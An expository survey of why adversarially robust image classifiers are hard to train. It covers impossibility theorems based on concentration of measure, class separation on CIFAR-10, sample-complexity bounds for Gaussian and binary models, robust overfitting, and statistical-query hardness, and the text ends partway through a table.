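# Sample, computational and model-size barriers to adversarially robust classifiers

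## What a robust classifier is, and why the impossibility argument lost force

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In 2013 researchers showed that neural networks with high accuracy on ordinary photographs return wrong labels after small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. An adversarially robust classifier still returns the correct label after any small change to the input. Training one has proved much harder than training a classifier that is merely accurate, and researchers disagree about why. In 2018 several groups published theorems showing that no robust classifier exists under certain conditions, which seemed to settle the matter. Other proposed explanations involve the number of training examples, the computing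 time, the size of the network or the training procedure.

### Definitions, with CIFAR-10 as the running case

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks. Each photograph is a list of $d = 3072$ numbers between 0 and 1 (32 by 32 pixels, three colours). The *perturbation set* of an image contains all the changed versions that the adversary may present. Usually these are the images within $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 0.031, of the original in the maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest difference in any single number. The adversary may therefore shift all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

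Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the *robust error* of a classifier $f$ as

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\exists\, x' \in B(x) : f(x') \neq y\right],$$

where $B(x)$ is the perturbation set of $x$ and $y$ its label. One bad $x'$ is enough to make the image count as an error. *Robust accuracy* is the complement. Some theorists compare $f(x')$ with the true label of $x'$ instead of the label of $x$. The two definitions agree as long as a small change never alters what the picture shows, which is nearly but not quite true of CIFAR-10 at this radius.

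Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard for neural networks in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, so most published figures are bounds. An attack searches the perturbation set for a misclassified $x'$, typically by following the gradient of the loss. If the search fails, the image counts as robust, although a better search might have succeeded. Attacks therefore give upper bounds on robust accuracy, and weak attacks have made many defences look more robust than they are. AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, makes the figures for different classifiers comparable.

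Lower bounds can come from the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest rate at which a function's output can change with its input. If the correct label's score exceeds every other score by at least $m$, and no score changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance, then no perturbation smaller than $m/(2L)$ can change the decision.

The standard method for obtaining a robust network is *adversarial training*, which tries to solve

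$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \text{loss}(\theta, x')\right].$$

For each batch of training images, adversarial training searches for the worst perturbations, then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The idealised version is *robust empirical risk minimization* (RERM), which picks the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set from a given class. Adversarial training approximates RERM by replacing the count of errors with a smooth loss and the worst perturbation with the worst one found, and by using gradient descent, which may not reach the minimum.

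A classifier can have low robust error on its training set but high robust error on new images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one, the latter being the best published robust accuracy at the time. The drop of about 50 points in robust accuracy from training data to new images is the *robust generalization gap*. *Sample complexity* is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a stated error with high probability.

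### The concentration argument and its conditions

The impossibility theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of some high-dimensional distributions. When a distribution has this property, any set that holds a non-negligible share of the probability mass is a short distance from almost every point. So if the inputs a classifier gets wrong hold 1% of the mass, nearly every input it gets right is close to an error, and an adversary can reach that error with a small change. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved this for concentrated distributions in general. The proof does not depend on the shape of the error set, so no choice of architecture or training method helps.

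A version with explicit constants comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* Suppose the data lie on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions and the classifier assigns some class at most half of the sphere. The rest of the sphere, widened by $\varepsilon$, then covers almost everything. A random point of the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

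$$1 - V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where $V$ is the peak density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. Take $d = 3072$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a class spread evenly over half the sphere, so that $V = 2$. Fewer than three points in ten million are safe.

The half-space condition is mild. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which restates the result for data in a cube, describes it as a condition that any classifier with more than two classes reasonably meets. The density condition is more restrictive. In the example above, the guarantee becomes empty once $V$ passes about seven million, which is a low threshold in 3,072 dimensions. Shortening every side of a cube by half a percent leaves only about two ten-millionths of its volume, so data that are even slightly confined in each direction can have a density in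 the millions. Photographs are confined much more than that, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

The norm matters too. Pixel values fill a cube rather than a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues found their cube bound weak in the maximum norm. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the simple form of their lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative for every distribution. A tighter form, applied to a class that the classifier assigns to a tenth of the cube, guarantees nothing once the class's peak density exceeds about twelve times the uniform density.

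High dimension alone also does not rule out a robust classifier. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the smallest perturbation that fools every classifier grows in proportion to the length of the image vectors, so the extra pixels made the problem no harder in principle. They suspected that the limits for complicated image classes, such as those of CIFAR-10, are worse than intuition suggests. But they called the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the adversary and the norm.

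### What measurements on images found

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates from samples whether photographs are concentrated in the required sense. It looks for a set that holds a given share of the data and grows as little as possible when widened by $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and a required share of 5%, the best set it found grew to 18.1%. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched among half-spaces instead and found one that grew only to 6.3%. A classifier that erred on exactly that half-space would have a robust accuracy of 93.7%, so concentration alone cannot explain why networks fail on half of the images.

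The 93.7% should not be taken as a target, though. Zhang and Evans object in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) that the search ignores the labels. In a simple model with two Gaussian clusters, the set that grows least lies far from the boundary between the classes, where any sensible learner is right. Human annotators tend to disagree much more about images that the best networks get wrong than about images picked at random. When Zhang and Evans restricted the search to sets with roughly that much disagreement, the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy fell. The lower ceiling applies to classifiers that make the same kinds of errors as today's networks, so it does not revive the impossibility argument.

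In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked the more direct question of how far apart images with different labels are, and computed exact nearest neighbours in the maximum norm for four datasets to answer it. If two such images lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the adversary may be able to turn both into the same picture, and then no classifier can label both correctly.

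| Dataset | Usual $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Closest differently labelled pair in the training set | Closest test image to a differently labelled training image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images with different labels is more than three times as far apart as a conflict would require. SVHN has the smallest margin, and its training figure holds only after removing three bad examples out of 73,257 (one image appears twice with different labels, and one is mostly noise). Restricted ImageNet also needed a small number of bad examples removed.

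Suppose every two points of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest point. An image of a dog is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least $2r$ from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from the dog class and more than $r$ from the others, so its label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues use this argument to show that separated classes always have a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust at radius $r$, and that this classifier comes from a function with a bounded local Lipschitz constant.

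*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) describes more generally which distributions escape the theorems. Pal, Sulam and Vidal call the property "concentration", meaning that the data is packed into a small part of the space. This is different from the concentration in the theorems, which makes errors lie near almost every point. The paper proves that the packing is necessary for robustness. If some classifier has robust error at most $\delta$ against Euclidean perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, then at least one class puts $1-\delta$ of its mass on a set whose volume shrinks like $e^{-d\varepsilon}$. The set is small because its points must lie at least $\varepsilon$ inside the class's region, and in high dimension nearly all of that region's volume is within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary.

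Packing each class into a small set is not enough for a robust classifier to exist, since two classes could occupy the same set. A robust classifier does exist if, as Pal and colleagues also require, each class puts almost none of its mass within $2\varepsilon$ of the sets that hold the others. One of their examples uses the same sphere as the impossibility theorem. The first class lies in a small cap around a point, with a density that rises without limit towards the centre, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut along the edge of the cap is robust because little of either class lies near the edge. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues still holds, but it guarantees nothing here because the peak density is infinite.

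### What separation leaves open

None of this produces a robust classifier for photographs. The argument from separation uses the distance to a whole class, such as every dog picture the distribution could produce, but the distances were measured only on a finite set of images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out nearly identical images with different labels, but they expect such images to be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

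A separation of 0.212 in the maximum norm requires only one of the 3,072 numbers to differ by 54 steps out of 255. I would put more weight on this second difference if the aim is to build something.

Two pictures of dogs can easily differ by as much. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training image is guaranteed to withstand the adversary only if the nearest training image of the right class is closer than any image of another class by more than $2\varepsilon$. The table does not report distances within a class.

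When Yang and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack was about 93% on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images. Their best variant combined TRADES, another robust training method, with dropout (switching off random units during training). It reached 52.3% on the test images, with a gap of 26.5 points between training and test accuracy. A robust classifier may well exist for these images, but these training methods did not produce one.

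Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons for such failures: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet. With the size of the network added, there are five separate things to ask about a classification task:

- **Existence.** Does any function at all have low robust error on this distribution?
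- **Samples.** Do $n$ training examples contain enough information to single out such a function?
- **Computation.** Can some algorithm find it from those examples in feasible time?
- **Size.** Can a network with $p$ parameters represent it?
- **Training method.** Does the procedure in use, usually adversarial training by gradient descent, arrive at it?

An invented task shows how the answers can differ. Each input is a string of 1,000 numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the adversary may shift each number by up to 0.5. The label is "even" if a fixed, secret subset of the positions contains an even number of $-1$s, and "odd" otherwise. A robust classifier exists. It rounds every number back to $+1$ or $-1$ and then counts the $-1$s in the secret positions, which gives it zero robust error.

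Suppose a learner gets 500 random examples. Each example gives one equation about the secret subset, and 500 equations in 1,000 unknowns leave at least $2^{500}$ subsets that fit. On almost every new string, half of these subsets give "even" and half give "odd", so the learner can only guess. A robust classifier exists, but 500 examples are too few to find it.

With 1,100 examples, almost certainly only one subset fits, and a computer can find it in moments by solving the equations. If a random tenth of the training labels are wrong, about 4,000 examples are still enough to identify the secret subset, because it disagrees with the fewest labels, but no known method finds it in feasible time. This problem is called learning parity with noise, and Bubeck and colleagues mention it among the problems that researchers believe are computationally hard.

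With correct labels, computation is easy again, but a linear classifier with 1,001 parameters cannot represent the rule even when the secret subset has only two positions, because no single flat cut separates "even" from "odd". A network with two hidden layers of about a thousand units each can represent it, with the first layer rounding and the second counting. If the secret subset is large, ordinary gradient descent would still probably miss the rule, although solving the equations finds it from the same data. Gradient descent works from averages over examples, and those averages are almost the same whichever subset is secret.

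The invented task is limited in what it can explain about CIFAR-10, where ordinary accuracy is easy to reach but robust accuracy is hard. In the invented task, rounding removes every perturbation, so a learner that reaches ordinary accuracy needs no further learning to be robust, and all the difficulties above are also difficulties of ordinary learning.

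## 2018: robust learning can need more samples than ordinary learning

The robust generalization gap that Schmidt and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 looks like a shortage of data, since a learner with too few examples tends to fit those examples and miss the general rule. But the same 50,000 training images were enough for good ordinary accuracy, so Schmidt and colleagues asked whether robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, regardless of the network used. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so they proved their results for two artificial distributions.

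### Two Gaussian classes

In the first distribution, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers and $\theta$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt d$ that the learner doesn't know. A simple case is a $\theta$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. The two class means then differ by 2 in every number, with noise of size $\sigma$ on top.

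Multiplying an input by its label gives $\theta$ plus noise, whichever class the input came from. The learner averages these products over its $n$ labelled examples to get a vector $w$, then classifies a new input by the sign of $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$.

Without an adversary, $n = 1$ is enough. For a new input of class $+1$, the score $w \cdot x$ has mean $w \cdot \theta$. The noise in $w$ nearly cancels in this sum, which leaves about $d$. The noise in the new input gives the score a standard deviation of $\sigma \lVert w \rVert_2$, where $\lVert w \rVert_2 \approx \sqrt{d(1+\sigma^2)}$. To cause an error, the noise must pull the score below zero, a distance of

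$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

standard deviations. For large $\sigma$ this is roughly $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$, so it stays at a comfortable size as long as $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. The noise in each single number can be much larger than the signal, because $d$ weak hints add up.

An adversary who may shift each number by up to $\varepsilon$ will shift it against the sign of $w_i$. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which is $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. The robust error is then exactly

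$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) give this formula in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. The noise in $w$ cancels in $w \cdot \theta$ but not in $\lVert w \rVert_1$, where every weight counts with its absolute value. A noisy $w$ therefore costs little without an adversary and a lot with one.

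Take $d = 3072$, as in CIFAR-10, with entries of $\theta$ equal to $\pm 1$, $\sigma = 3.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With one training example, the average score is 3.9 standard deviations from an error, so the ordinary error is about 0.005%. The signal adds about 1 to the score per input number. The weights have an average size of 3.06, so the adversary can subtract $0.5 \times 3.06 = 1.53$ per input number, and most scores change sign. The robust error is 98%, much worse than the 50% error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

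More examples shrink the noise in $w$ (the values are for a typical draw of the training data):

| Examples averaged | Average size of a weight | Removed by the adversary, per number (signal: 1.00) | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.06 | 1.53 | 98% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 74% |
| 3 | 1.89 | 0.94 | 36% |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.78 | 4% |
| 7 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.01% |
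| 55 | 1.01 | 0.50 | below one in a billion |

The general upper bound follows the same reasoning. Since $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is at most $\sqrt d\,\lVert w\rVert_2$, the average score keeps the correct sign under attack whenever $w\cdot\theta/\lVert w\rVert_2$ exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With $n$ examples, this ratio is about $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$. When $n$ is small compared with $\sigma^2$, the ratio is close to $\sqrt{dn}/\sigma$, and the condition becomes $n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. For $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$, the learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that $64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples bring the robust error to 1% or less if $\sigma$ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$ and $\varepsilon$ lies between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. Below that range of $\varepsilon$, one example is enough even under attack.

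### A limit for every algorithm

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed with many fewer examples than averaging needs. They draw each entry of $\theta$ at random from a standard normal distribution and ask what can be inferred about $\theta$ from the training data.

Given $n$ examples, $\theta$ follows another normal distribution. Its centre $m$ is the average of the noisy copies, multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$ because part of that average is noise. Given only these examples, new inputs of class $+1$ are distributed around $m$ and those of class $-1$ around $-m$, with the same spread.

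If no entry of $m$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract $m$ from every input of class $+1$ and add it to every input of class $-1$. Both classes are then centered at zero with the same spread, so they are indistinguishable. Any classifier learned from these examples therefore has an expected robust error of at least 50%.

It remains to ask when $m$ is small enough. Each entry of $m$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, and the largest of $d$ such entries is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times as big. With some room to spare, the proof finds that the adversary almost always succeeds if

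$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\ln d},$$

which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$. Up to the logarithm, this matches what averaging achieves.

The argument holds for any amount of computing time and any form of classifier, so a bigger network or a better optimiser would not help. The adversary doesn't need to see the classifier, because it can compute one shift per class from the training data, and that shift works against every classifier trained on the same data. Researchers had already observed something similar in neural networks, where an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

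The bound's constants are weak, though. In the worked example, $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\ln d)$ is about 0.05, so the bound does not rule out robust learning from a single example. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.5 and $\sigma$ at about half of $d^{1/4}$, the bound only starts to rule this out at around four million dimensions. The table gives a better idea of the gap. At the size of a CIFAR-10 image, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about seven. The theorem is useful for showing how the gap grows with $d$, but it can't tell us how many more photographs robust learning would need.

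Schmidt and colleagues also give two reasons why the bound might not apply to images. The noise may be smaller relative to the signal than the model assumes. The bound is also an average over all directions of $\theta$, so a learner with prior knowledge of the right direction can succeed with less data. Convolutional networks already have some prior knowledge of this kind built in, since they treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

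### Binary data and the effect of rounding

The second distribution is like the first but has binary inputs. Every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the $i$-th number in an input equals $y\theta_i$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$ and $-y\theta_i$ otherwise. A small $\tau$ corresponds to a large $\sigma$. If $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one example is again enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. For $d = 3072$, the constants in the proof allow $\tau = 0.17$, which means each number equals $y\theta_i$ with probability 67%.

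Linear classifiers are again vulnerable to attack. Even a linear classifier built from the exact $\theta$ has an average score of only $2\tau d$, and the adversary can reduce it by $\varepsilon d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, about 0.5 in this example, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it learns from. For smaller perturbations, a linear classifier needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$ examples to do appreciably better than guessing. Since $\varepsilon$ is now of order $d^{-1/4}$, this is again about $\sqrt d$, up to the logarithm.

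The difficulty disappears if the classifier first rounds every number to $+1$ or $-1$, as in the invented task with the secret subset, because rounding undoes any shift smaller than 1. With this change, the linear rule learned from one example has a robust error of at most 1% for every $\varepsilon$ below 1.

The two distributions are about equally easy for an ordinary learner, and they differ by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$ for a robust one. Within the binary distribution, the same factor separates linear classifiers from classifiers that round first. So ordinary sample complexity says little about robust sample complexity, which depends on the distribution and, when the limit isn't information-theoretic, on the family of classifiers. (How many examples a given family needs on the worst possible distribution is a separate question, which later work took up.)

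MNIST's handwritten digits are well suited to testing the rounding result because most of their pixels are close to black or white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with a fixed two-channel thresholding layer. One channel sets every pixel below $\varepsilon$ to zero, and the other does the same for every pixel below $1-\varepsilon$. With this layer, the network needed far fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it came close to the best published robustness without any other change to the network or its training. The original network could have learned such filters, so the fixed layer reduced the data needed without adding capacity. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take intermediate values, the same layer made no significant difference. MNIST was the main test for several early defences, and Schmidt and colleagues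 suspected that many of them had worked there because most of its pixels are close to black or white.

### Sharper rates, and more data that hurts

The Gaussian theorems cover a narrow case, with equal noise in all directions, little noise relative to the distance between the classes, and perturbations in the maximum norm. Dan and colleagues removed these restrictions. They measure the *excess* robust error, the amount by which a learner exceeds the best robust error that any classifier could have on the distribution. For equal noise in all directions, their central quantity is

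$$r = \frac{2}{\sigma}\min_{z}\lVert\theta - z\rVert_2,$$

where $z$ ranges over the allowed perturbations. In words, the adversary moves the two class means towards each other as far as it may, and $r$ is the remaining distance between them in units of the noise. The best possible robust error is $\bar\Phi(r/2)$.

On the hardest distribution with a given $r$, the excess robust error of the best learner is of order

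$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac{d}{n},$$

up to smaller terms in the exponent. Ordinary learning follows the same formula, with the original distance between the means in place of $r$. An adversary therefore leaves the dependence on $d/n$ unchanged and acts only by bringing the classes closer together. The price of this ranges widely. For unit noise and Euclidean perturbations, it is a constant factor if $\varepsilon$ is at most about $1/\lVert\theta\rVert_2$, and it can be exponential in $d$ if both $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$ are large. This rate describes how the last of the excess error disappears as $n$ grows, whereas the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues is about learners with a handful of examples, far fewer than $d$.

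Robust error depends on the direction of $\theta$ as well as its length. Dan and colleagues compare two distributions with unit noise and an adversary limited to $\varepsilon = 6/\sqrt d$ in the maximum norm. In the first, every entry of $\theta$ is $6/\sqrt d$. In the second, the first entry is 6 and the rest are zero. The two are equally easy to classify without the adversary. With the adversary, no classifier is robust on the first distribution, because the adversary can move both class means to zero. On the second, the best robust error approaches one in a billion as $d$ grows.

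Dan and colleagues also found that plain averaging can fail to reach the best possible robust error, however much data it uses. The average converges to $\theta$, which gives the best *ordinary* classifier. When the noise is equal in all directions, the best robust classifier in the maximum norm moves each entry of $\theta$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and drops the entries smaller than $\varepsilon$, since the adversary can reverse whatever they contribute. If the entries differ in size, the two classifiers point in different directions. In the worked example above, all entries have the same size, so averaging does not have this problem. An efficient algorithm that estimates the means and the noise and then makes this correction attains the optimal rate.

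With the same correction, more data can reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs. This happens in the worked example if the entries of $\theta$ are changed to $\pm 0.4$, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 3.7$ as before. With ten examples, noise pushes many entries of the average above 0.5 in size, and more of these have the right sign than the wrong one. The corrected classifier keeps these entries and misclassifies about 3% of unperturbed inputs, nearly the same as plain averaging. With 10,000 examples, the average is close to $\theta$, so the correction drops all but about ten of the 3,072 entries. The corrected classifier then misclassifies about 40% of unperturbed inputs, while plain averaging misclassifies about one in a billion.

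In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that adding training data can widen the gap in error between adversarially trained and ordinarily trained models. They proved this for maximum-norm attacks in both the Gaussian and the Bernoulli model, and determined if and when the gap begins to shrink. Experiments with linear regression showed the same effect. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) distinguish three cases by the strength of the adversary. More data help against a weak adversary. At medium strength, the robust model's error can fall, rise and fall again as the training set grows, and against a strong adversary more data increase the error.

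My modified example is extreme because an adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ can completely erase a signal of 0.4, so no robust classifier exists. The distances measured on CIFAR-10 give no reason to think this is true of photographs at the usual radius. But single features of a photograph may well be weaker than $\varepsilon$, and a robust learner should ignore those features even if that lowers its ordinary accuracy somewhat.

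Gaussian classes always overlap a little, whereas image classes appear to be separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) starts from classes that a hyperplane can separate with a margin of at least $r$ on each side, where $r$ is the perturbation radius. If the data only just satisfy this condition, then for some distributions a learner needs on the order of $d/\alpha$ examples to reach robust error $\alpha$, though it needs fewer to find an accurate classifier. With $d = 3072$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, that is about 300,000 examples, up to a constant. This lower bound holds for every $\ell_p$ norm. If the margin is $r + \gamma$ instead, with $\gamma > 0$, the number of examples needed has an upper bound that does not depend on the dimension.

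CIFAR-10 has plenty of extra margin between its closest images of different classes. The dimension-free bound still doesn't carry over, because it requires the margin around a linear decision boundary, and linear classifiers do poorly on CIFAR-10 even without an adversary. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers on training data and robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) agree that robust models need more examples. Their broader complaint is that most of the formal derivations they reviewed assume uniform, Gaussian or Bernoulli distributions, which are unrealistic for real datasets.

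### Experiments on images

To test the need for data in practice, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on nested, class-balanced random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and attack strength, they kept the best result over several training perturbations and network sizes, so that the results would depend more on the data than on any one network. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. SVHN is the most informative because its more than 600,000 training images are enough for the accuracy curves to flatten. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

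On the full MNIST training set, robust accuracy was around 90%, with only a small gap between training and new images. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always produce a gap as large as the one on CIFAR-10, which was about 50 points. The Gaussian theorem applies to every algorithm, but these curves only show how much data adversarial training needs, and another method might need less.

A later experiment showed that the size of the gap depends partly on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, followed robust error on test images through the whole of training. In ordinary deep learning, long training rarely hurts. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first planned reduction of the learning rate (the step size of gradient descent). It then rose to 51.4% by the end, while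 robust error on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this *robust overfitting*, and they found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Robust test error, best point | Robust test error, end | Ordinary test error, best point → end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
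| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones. The final ImageNet figures varied a lot from epoch to epoch. On the first three datasets, ordinary error fell slightly while robust error rose, so someone tracking only ordinary accuracy would not notice the problem.

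Stopping training early is an easy remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used the robust error on them to choose when to stop. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best stopping point in hindsight. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched newer methods that had seemed clearly better. The 43.4% robust error reported for TRADES also depended on early stopping, and it rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained the method to the end.

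On CIFAR-10, stopping training at the best point therefore raised robust accuracy by about 8 points with no change in the data. Robust accuracy at that point was still only 56.8%, against an ordinary accuracy of 86.1%, so most of the gap remained. Networks of every width overfitted, but wider ones had lower robust error both at their best point and at the end of training, so using a smaller network did not help.

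Other common remedies did worse than stopping early. At the end of training, the smaller network had a robust error of 53% or more with penalties on large weights, and about 49% with either cutout (masking a patch of each training image) or mixup (blending pairs of images). The only addition that clearly improved on early stopping was 500,000 more images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Combined with early stopping, they lowered the robust error to 40.2%.

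## 2018–2019: a robust classifier can exist and still be infeasible to find

In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning needs roughly $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary learning. If the gap could be much larger, a shortage of data might explain most failures of robust learning. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that for many tasks, a moderate number of examples is enough if computing time is unlimited. They then built a task in which robust learning is hard only because computing time is limited.

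### Enough data, given unlimited time

The theorem starts from a list of pairs of distributions, with one distribution per class in each pair. The learner knows the list but not which pair is the true one. If the vector $\theta$ in the Gaussian task has entries $\pm 1$, the list contains $2^d$ pairs, one for each $\theta$. Suppose that every pair has a perfectly robust classifier at radius $\varepsilon$. These classifiers form a list of $N$ candidates.

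The learner draws $n$ examples from each class and keeps any candidate that no allowed perturbation fools on any of them. The classifier belonging to the real entry always passes. A candidate with robust error above $\alpha$ on one of the classes passes with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^n \le e^{-\alpha n}$. The chance that any bad candidate passes is therefore at most $N e^{-\alpha n}$, which falls to one third when

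$$n = \frac{\ln(3N)}{\alpha}.$$

For $d = 3072$, $N = 2^d$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, this is about 213,000 examples per class. Doubling $N$ adds only 69 more. The radius $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in the formula because the proof counts a candidate as mistaken on an example if some perturbation fools it, and then proceeds as in ordinary learning. If the best candidates have robust error $\delta$ instead of zero, the learner picks the one with the lowest robust error on the training set (RERM). It then needs on the order of $(\delta+\alpha)/\alpha^2 \cdot \log N$ examples.

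The running time is another matter. A list of $2^{3072}$ candidates has about $10^{925}$ entries, and checking a single candidate on a single example already means searching a whole perturbation set. (Later work on sample complexity counts how many RERM problems a robust learner has to solve.)

The list can be infinite if a finite list covers it well enough. Two entries can share a candidate in the finite list if one can be turned into the other by moving a small share of the probability any distance, or all of it a short distance. That short distance is subtracted from the radius at which the learned classifier is robust. Bubeck and colleagues apply this to data that a neural network could generate from Gaussian noise. For a generator with $p$ weights of size at most $B$ in $\ell$ layers, $\log N$ is at most of order $p\,\ell \log(dB/\alpha)$.

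"Relatively few" examples therefore means few compared with an exponential number. For a generator with a million weights, ten layers and $B = 1$, the expression exceeds a hundred million at $\alpha = 1\%$, ignoring constants, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so many fewer images might be enough, but it can't show that 50,000 are.

The conclusion fails without a limit on the size of the list. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, describe data spread evenly over exponentially many points that are all far apart and have arbitrary labels. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest point is robust. But the label of one point gives no information about the others, so a learner may need exponentially many examples. In this case, $\log N$ is exponential in $d$.

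### A task that defeats learning from averages

Proving that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem is notoriously difficult, so Bubeck and colleagues proved hardness for a restricted family, the algorithms that fit Kearns's *statistical query model*. An algorithm in this model submits a function $h$ with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of $h$ over each class, with an error of up to $\tau$. It never sees individual examples. A query could estimate, for instance, how often the seventeenth pixel is brighter than one half. About $T/\tau^2$ examples are enough to simulate $T$ queries. Most common learning methods, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, fit this model because a gradient is an average over examples.

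To defeat such algorithms, the two classes must have nearly the same averages and still be far apart. In one dimension this is easy to arrange:

| Distribution | Values (probability) | Mean | Mean square | Mean cube | Mean fourth power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard normal | all real numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Two points | −1 (1/2), +1 (1/2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
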